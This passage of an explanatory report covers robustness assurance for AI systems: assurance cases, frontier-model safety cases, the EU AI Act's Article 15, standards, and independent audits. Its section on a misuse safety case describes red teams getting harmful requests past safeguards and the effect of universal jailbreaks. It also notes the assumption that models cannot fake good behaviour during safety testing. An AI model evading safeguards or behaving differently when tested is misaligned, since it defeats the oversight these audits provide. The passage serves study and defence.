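The last claim has almost no support on the day of delivery, because the log is empty. The owner could therefore start with one vehicle in an aisle that few people use, and extend its area as the log grows.

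Writing the argument out also shows that the first row is about single images, while the robustness claim is about encounters. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step in an argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The step from images to encounters isn't deductive, so the case needs a separate test that counts encounters.

### Dealing with the failed lower bound

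The team could repeat the test with about 4,060 images, but the network would pass only if its measured rate were again at least 88%. A network whose true rate is exactly 88% would fail about half the time. To give such a network a 90% chance of passing, the team would need roughly 11,000 new images.

If that is too expensive, the team can narrow the claim. For example, the vehicle could be allowed to run only above 100 lux and made to stop when a sensor reads less. The team would need a new test at 100 lux and evidence that the light sensor works. The warehouse would also lose service whenever the lamps fail. Retraining on more dim images may be better in the long run, but the team would have to repeat the proof and the attack test as well.

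The team could also add the laser scanner, which triggers the brakes without using the network. The hazard analysis may then show that the vehicle is safe with a lower detection rate, but the team must derive the new rate from that analysis, not from the failed result. Until one of these remedies works, the first row should stay in the case as an unsupported claim.

### Why confidence figures cannot simply be multiplied

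If the team has repaired the first row, and each of the five claims now has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%, provided the claims are independent. Otherwise, it can lie anywhere between 75% and 95%.

These claims are not independent. A detection distance of 4 metres is sufficient only if the brakes stop the vehicle within 3 metres. The fallback uses the same brakes, and the scanner would too, so an oily floor could cause all three to fail. A better calculation would need an estimate of how often the floor is oily, which none of the tests provides.

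The 95% attached to a test result is also not the probability that the claim is true. A proof has no such figure, though its premises can be wrong. Multiplying these figures penalises careful work, because dividing the same case into 20 claims at 95% each would lower the result to 36%, while leaving out an awkward claim would raise it. In 2017 Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that these methods can give implausible results.

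A safer practice is to judge each step separately, state which claims share an assumption, and say which doubts the owner is accepting.

### Trusting the model or guarding it

Engineers disagree about how much of the argument should depend on the AI component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that assurance is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They hold that tests alone cannot justify trust, because engineers also need to know how a system works and how it fails, which they know for conventional software but not for a neural network. They would therefore treat the network as an untrusted black box and check it with external guards.

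One reason to use assurance cases is that tests alone cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, including a designer of driver-assistance systems who aims for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through tests alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

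Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, likewise recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. This support isn't fully independent, since Bloomfield's 2020 paper lists him as working at Adelard.

Others try to establish confidence in the model itself. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) attaches a measure of uncertainty to properties of a component, such as its accuracy. Much of AMLAS (stages 2 to 5) also concerns the model. The best argument for this approach is that many tasks have no simple independent check. For example, a hospital wouldn't need a neural network to detect cancer in scans if a short conventional program could do it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may have to use AI too, in which case someone must show that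 the guard and the network don't fail together.

For the warehouse vehicle, the guard is the better basis for the assurance case, and the failed dim-light test matters less with the scanner in place. But the case still needs evidence about how the network handles anything above the scanner's beam. The two approaches also have more in common than their slogans suggest, since AMLAS starts with the hazards of the whole system and allows for backups.

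Both approaches are hard to apply to general-purpose language models. AMLAS needs a described operating domain and data with known right answers, and a chatbot that will discuss anything has neither. Guards are easy to build only for some outputs. Ordinary software can check that a timetable written by a model never puts two classes in one room at the same time, but it can't check medical advice. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that checking a system built around a language model will probably involve more AI. Safeguard classifiers are guards of this kind, and attackers can fool them too. Limits on what an agent may do are more dependable, but they don't help when the text itself is harmful.

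### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have responded by arguing about specific harms instead of general safety. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument: that the model can't do the harmful thing (inability), that it can't do so given its safeguards (control), and that it could but consistently won't (trustworthiness). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes inability and control cases for misuse. Inability is the easiest to argue but stops being true as models improve. Developers then have to rely on control arguments, which depend on robust safeguards.

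Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, present a control case for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Its top claim is that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above a set threshold. The case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

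The developer first pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long each success takes. During this test, the developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts but adds the time that a ban would have cost them, which a separate team has measured. A model then converts time into risk:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying. If a novice would need 10 weeks with an unguarded assistant to reach a given chance of success, and evading the safeguards would take another 20, the novice would need 30 weeks to reach the same chance with safeguards in place.

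Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 people a year make an attempt and that anyone who completes the requests has a 5% chance of success. If eight people would persist for the 10 weeks the requests take with an unguarded assistant, it leads to 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 successes a year. If only one would persist for the 30 weeks they take with the guarded assistant, it leads to 0.05. The developer subtracts the successes expected without any assistant, multiplies the difference by the damage per success, and compares the result with the threshold.

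A universal jailbreak would remove the extra 20 weeks, and the risk would climb back towards 0.4. The climb would be gradual because attempts take time. In a simulation with example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold after the safeguards collapsed. The developer therefore keeps the red team working after release and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of detecting a rising risk. A month would be too slow if an attacker could cause great harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

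This argument relies on resilience as much as robustness, and it is more credible than a promise that nobody will break the safeguards. The UK institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that the level of protection varied between companies. But the month starts only when the developer recognises the danger, so with three months in total, the developer has about two to discover a jailbreak that the people using it may be sharing privately.

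Other premises are weaker. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, although publicity could easily have that effect. Most of the inputs are expert estimates, and doubling the estimated number of attempts doubles the result. The case also requires the model to behave in tests as it does in use. The support for this is partly a judgement that models in 2025 couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and a developer would have to establish that again for every new model. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

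### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for this for years, and would rather have engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

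Defenders of assurance cases reply that the people who write a case should search for defeaters and record them beside the claims they threaten. In the warehouse case, a defeater might be that only 40 of the 2,000 dim images show dark clothing and that the network found the worker in 28 of them, a detection rate of 70% with an interval from about 56% to 84%. The team can answer the doubt with more images, or the owner can require bright vests, in which case the argument will depend on workers wearing them. If nobody does either, whoever approves the vehicle has to explicitly accept the doubt.

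Recording doubts helps only if somebody has thought of them, and authors who believe in their product may list only the doubts they can answer. An independent reviewer with access to the raw results is more likely to ask how many workers wore dark clothes. The reviewer's independence has to be real, because someone the supplier pays and can replace has a reason not to press the question.

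## Laws, standards and independent audits

The warehouse's owner can turn down a vehicle with a weak assurance case, but the people who work beside it usually have no say in the purchase. Laws set requirements on their behalf. Standards turn these requirements into tasks for engineers, and auditors check whether the engineers have done them. The EU has the most detailed law of this kind for AI, although work on the law's robustness standard has barely begun.

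### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system or sells it under its own name. Article 15, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, sets the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in five paragraphs. The warehouse vehicle can illustrate what each paragraph would mean in practice.

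Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of all three properties and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A vehicle that passes its tests on delivery but misses more people as its lens ages would not comply. The Act doesn't define "appropriate", but Article 8 requires providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art. A lower detection rate may therefore be appropriate for a vehicle with a laser scanner than for one that relies only on its camera.

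Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It places no duty on providers, but they need these benchmarks and methods because, without agreed measurements, two honest engineers can test the same vehicle and disagree about whether it complies.

Under paragraph 3, providers declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. It doesn't mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to give the level of robustness that the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The vehicle's buyer should therefore learn from the instructions that detection falls from 95% to 88% of images at 50 lux.

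Paragraph 4 covers accidents and requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or around it, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Article 9, on risk management, suggests a practical limit to this duty, since it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Without a limit, the duty would never end, because a maker can always add another sensor. Measures can be technical or organisational, such as a rule that a supervisor looks down the aisle before restarting a vehicle.

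Paragraph 4 allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but doesn't require it. If a provider uses a backup, an assessor has to check that it doesn't share the main system's weaknesses.

The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose the vehicle labels its own camera images and its maker trains the next version on them. If the network misses 10 of 1,000 crouching workers and nobody notices, those 10 images enter the training data as pictures of an empty aisle, and the next version may miss more. The maker could have people label a random sample by hand, and could keep a fixed test set that the vehicle never labels.

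Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attacks by unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Lawyers can dispute whether the paragraph covers jailbreaks by a system's own users, because a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot he pays for is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

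Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both accidents and attacks, but the Act treats resistance to attack as cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the two vocabularies in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The mismatch can leave gaps in testing. When a smear blinds the vehicle's camera, paragraph 4 applies if the smear is dust and paragraph 5 applies if it is a saboteur's paint, so a provider that assigns the two paragraphs to different teams may find that neither tested for smears.

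### From a requirement to a product on sale

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under one of the EU laws in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Or it may serve one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants.

Providers were originally due to meet these requirements from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to the regulation's opening text, late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's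 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The vehicle's person detector qualifies, but a program that only finds the fastest route doesn't. Because the test depends on intended purpose, a supplier might be tempted to describe a detector as a convenience feature. The Omnibus amends EU machinery law as well, so the maker of a warehouse vehicle has to read both laws to find out which duties apply.

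The path is simpler for a company that sells software for ranking job applications, which falls under Annex III:

1. The company turns Article 15 into a robustness claim. It might promise that an applicant's rank among 100 changes by no more than two places when the same CV arrives as a scan instead of a text file.
2. It looks for a harmonised standard and follows it, or it chooses its own method and justifies the choice.
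3. It sets up a quality management system, tests the software and records the results in its technical documentation.
4. It carries out the conformity assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which tells buyers that the product meets EU law.
5. After the sale, it collects data on how the software performs. It must repair or withdraw software that no longer complies, and it generally has 15 days at most to report a serious incident.

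The company carries out the step 4 assessment itself, as providers do for most Annex III purposes. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for many products under Annex I. Employers may start using the ranking software before any outsider has examined the robustness evidence, although authorities can demand the documentation later. In a 2024 brief, the Commission's Joint Research Centre names quality management and conformity assessment as the means of ensuring compliance, and in this case the same company is responsible for both.

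A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider planned them and documented them in the first assessment.

### Where the European standards stand

The European Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to disprove compliance if they doubt a system. A weak standard could therefore do more harm than no standard, since it would protect suppliers who had done little testing.

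CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write these standards, are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that too.

| Subject | Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
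| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out for comment since May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate part, under development |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Project begun on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, a quality management standard, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date of its legal effect. The standard changes little for robustness, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". It supports Article 17, which concerns the provider's procedures for documentation, control and monitoring, and following it creates no presumption that a system meets the robustness requirements in Article 15.

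Accuracy and robustness used to share one planned document, prEN 18229-2. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, cites it as a key reference in a non-binding guide on robustness, published to help companies until the standards are available. The committee appears to have split the document since then. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists Part 2 as transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes accuracy as Part 4, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, gives robustness its own Part 5. DIN still sells Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes transparency, so a company looking for guidance on robustness could order the wrong draft.

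CEN and CENELEC have little time to finish Part 5. The project began just under 16 months before the requirements apply to Annex III systems, and EN 18286 took about four months to get from approval to the Official Journal. At the same pace, they would have to approve the robustness standard by about August 2027, a year after starting. They may manage this if they can reuse text from the old combined draft. If they miss that date, providers will still have to comply with Article 15 but will have to justify their own methods. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" as a substitute, which carry the same presumption of conformity.

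The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure. Normally their members comment on a draft and then vote on a corrected version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they may skip the second vote if the first consultation goes well, and leave the comments for the next version. A first edition could therefore be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. The presumption of conformity would apply to the imperfect edition too, which weakens the argument that an imperfect standard is more useful to engineers than none.

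### The cybersecurity draft

The draft on cybersecurity is much further along and gives some idea of how specific such a standard can be. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* reproduces its opening pages and table of contents. Under the draft, providers first describe the system's circumstances and assets, then its vulnerabilities, the threats and the resulting risks. They choose measures against the same five kinds of attack or weakness as in Article 15, and the draft covers prevention, detection, response, resolution and control for each.

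The chapter on testing covers adversarial tests, tests of resistance to poisoning and red-team exercises. Separate clauses cover what the attacker knows and which events in a system's life call for testing.

The draft states that it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the clause on acceptance criteria begins on the same page as four other headings, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for every attack on every type of system. Providers may use alternatives when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify this in their documentation. The draft also states that it does not guarantee protection against all attacks. Its flexibility suits a field in which attackers soon make fixed tests obsolete, but an assessor then has to judge a written justification instead of comparing a number with a limit.

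The robustness standard will face the same difficulty. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that the planned standards apply across all sectors and still lack the detail that a robustness claim needs. The paper proposes several layers of standards that take account of the use, the data and the model. For example, a general layer could require every provider to state a disturbance and a threshold, and a layer for industrial vehicles could specify lighting of 50 lux and a minimum detection rate. Writing the industry layers requires experts from each industry, and CEN and CENELEC are already behind schedule on the general layer.

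Outsiders have trouble following these choices. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that the AI standards committee doesn't publish its agendas, minutes or list of members. The Ombudsman called these significant issues because harmonised standards are part of EU law. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she asked the Commission to improve transparency. People who have to work beside AI systems should at least be able to find out whether the companies that sell those systems dominate the discussion of a threshold.

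### NIST's voluntary framework

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers similar topics but is not legally binding. Its MEASURE function describes what organisations should evaluate, and its MANAGE function covers how they should respond to the results.

| Item | What the organisation does | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.5 | Demonstrates validity and reliability, and documents how far results apply beyond the original conditions | Records that nobody tested sloping floors |
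| MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluates safety regularly, keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance and shows that the system can fail safely | Freezes the camera image and measures the stopping distance |
| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluates and documents security and resilience | Tries printed patterns, then times the restart after a camera fault |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Follows procedures to respond to and recover from unknown risks | Restricts the fleet to one aisle after a new kind of failure |
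| MANAGE 2.4 | Sets up ways to override or deactivate a system, and assigns responsibility for them | Names the supervisor who may stop all vehicles |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Carries out a monitoring plan that includes incident response, recovery and change management | Reviews every needless stop and bumper contact |

The NIST framework gives more attention to shutdown and recovery than Article 15 does, and a company can use it as a checklist today. But under item 2.6, an organisation judges the remaining risk against its own tolerance, so a warehouse whose operator accepts one collision a month could follow every item and still be dangerous to work in. No authority checks whether an organisation has followed the framework unless a contract or law refers to it. The item numbers come from version 1.0, and NIST is taking comments on a draft successor, so such a contract should specify the version.

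### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those bodies.

Suppose the vehicle's maker has a procedure for testing in dim light. Its engineers carry out the test, record that the lower bound falls short of the criterion, and send the result to a manager, who approves a plan to retest next year. A certifier may find this in order even though the vehicle still misses too many people at 50 lux, because the organisation identified the problem, recorded it and assigned someone to deal with it.

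A company with an approved management system can still sell an unsafe product, as a case from medicine shows. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that such certification bodies had no general duty to examine devices or make unannounced visits, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits.

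A certificate still has some value to a buyer. A company that keeps good records is more likely to have the test results a buyer asks for and to notice when a procedure fails. A buyer should ask for those results as well as the certificate.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough for European companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard, EN 18286. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 don't have to start again. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a guide to the new standard from the British standards body BSI, points them to a mapping between their existing system and the Act's obligations.

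### Planned changes to medical AI

Ordinary regulatory approval works badly for software that improves often. If every update to a model that reads chest x-rays needs a new application, the manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place for months. But if the manufacturer can make any update without one, the approval soon describes a version that is no longer in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan, under a power that Congress gave it in 2022. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may still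 need one.

For the x-ray model, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner if the new version still finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of cases. A manufacturer whose update finds only 91% can't release it under the plan. The acceptance criterion is therefore set before the update is tested, and an outside body has seen it.

If the plan's criterion compared each version only with the one before and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 95% to 85% and still pass every test. A fixed minimum rate prevents this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test cases from time to time.

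A plan can cover only the changes somebody foresees, so it helps little with a surprise like the surge in sepsis alerts during Covid-19.

### Aviation's proposed rules

European aviation regulation places more emphasis on defining where a model may operate. Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, so the EU brings them in through aviation law. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed rules in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07* for machine learning in systems that assist people or work with them.

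EASA developed its approach, which it calls learning assurance, from earlier concept papers. Developers define the operating domain and show that their data represent it. They verify the model after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. While the system is in use, monitors check that conditions stay inside the domain.

The second verification serves the same purpose as the one in AMLAS. The monitors are harder to get right. In the runway experiment, they rejected 41% of all images. That is an inconvenience for a pilot who can land without the system, but an aircraft with no other way to find the runway couldn't use monitors that reject so many images.

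Both schemes are more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act because their regulators know what kind of product they are assessing. The FDA can ask how many tumours a model finds, while Article 15 has to cover tumour detectors, exam graders and warehouse vehicles. This supports sector standards, though they would help little with general-purpose models, which don't belong to any sector.

### The case for outside auditors

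A buyer usually can't tell a well-tested vehicle from one that is only well advertised. If two suppliers both promise robustness, the one that paid for 3,000 test encounters has higher costs and gains no advantage unless buyers trust its results. An independent certificate would give buyers results they can trust and avoid repeated testing. Twenty buyers who each ran 3,000 encounters would run 60,000 in total, while a certifier could run 3,000 once for all of them. Each buyer would still have to check whether its own warehouse matches the conditions in the certificate.

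The UK wants to build an industry that can do such work. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, identifies problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. The government plans to bring organisations together to develop a code of ethics and a description of the skills that assurance professionals need, and has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Starting with skills is sensible while technical standards are unfinished, because there is little yet to certify products against. But without a pass threshold, even skilled auditors can only describe a system, so a buyer who wants a yes or no has to set the threshold.

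*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for the most capable models. The lowest involves an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, auditors check continuously and can detect deliberate deception by the company. Readers could use the levels to judge how much confidence to place in a clean report. If an auditor spends three weeks with a model and finds no universal jailbreak, that report should inspire less confidence than one from an auditor who reads internal test records all year. The levels describe how thorough the audit is, so even a dangerous model could be audited at the highest level.

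The United States has moved quickly towards outside audits of AI companies, though without a law. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month later. The auditors can arrange access and read documents in the meantime, but anything they conclude before the standards exist will rest on criteria that they or the companies have chosen.

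An auditor could check a company's controls, for example by confirming that it has a safety team that can delay a release, without testing the model's robustness to attacks such as prompt injection. Whether the accord produces evidence about robustness will depend on what the minimum standards require.

*Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on an EU programme that could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in Europe. Such audits would go further than the American accord because companies could not withdraw from them.

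### What auditors need to see

Auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs work under the same limits as a black-box attacker. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need access to a model's internal workings and to information such as training methods and the developer's own test results. For example, an auditor who has the weights of the vehicle's network can compute the most harmful pattern instead of guessing it.

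Companies object that weights and test records are valuable secrets, and that every extra copy increases the risk of theft. This is a good reason not to send the weights to an auditor's office, but a weaker one for refusing access altogether, since auditors can work on the company's premises or run their own programs on its servers without downloading the model. If a company still refuses, the audit report should list what the auditor asked for and didn't get, so that readers can judge how much the conclusion depends on the missing material.

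### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of payment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported values just below the legal limit when the true values were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

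The six companies in the White House Accord are to hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, and auditors in both fields have reputations to protect, but financial auditors also face licensing, liability and inspections by a regulator, which AI auditors mostly don't yet. A shared fund that paid randomly assigned auditors would be easy to organise for six companies, but few auditors currently have the skills, and many of those who do may have worked for one of the six.

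Gujarat's repeated measurements would be harder to copy in AI audits, because pollution has a legal limit and an accepted instrument for measuring it. Two competent, honest red teams can attack the same model and get different results, so if the second team finds a jailbreak that the first didn't report, that doesn't prove the first team lied.

### Judging without a threshold

No law or published standard states how many people a warehouse vehicle may fail to detect, or how many hours a chatbot's safeguards must hold. An auditor can still check whether the provider set and justified its own acceptance criterion before the test, and whether the sample was large enough, although some engineers think an auditor can't give an opinion until somebody sets these limits. For example, an auditor can reject an assurance case with a criterion of 87% if nobody can explain why the provider chose that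 figure.

This leaves open whether the criterion is strict enough. Somebody has to decide how much risk workers should bear in exchange for cheaper deliveries, and neither the supplier nor an auditor it pays is well placed to do that. Regulators could begin with products whose failures are easy to count. If they publish the criteria they accept, later suppliers can compare their own against them.

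### Audits of models that keep changing

If an audit takes eight weeks and a company updates its model every two weeks, the finished report describes a version that is four updates behind the current one.

Repeating the whole audit for every update would be too slow, and some practitioners have suggested retesting only after changes that could affect the claim, but it is hard to know which changes those are. Waymo's engineers, for example, presumably didn't expect their August 2025 update to send cars past stopped school buses. It would be safer for the auditor to choose a set of automatic tests that run on every version, keep some of them secret from the developers, and return for a full audit after a major change or an incident. The company would also have to give the auditor the right to see every failed test, including those from versions it never released.
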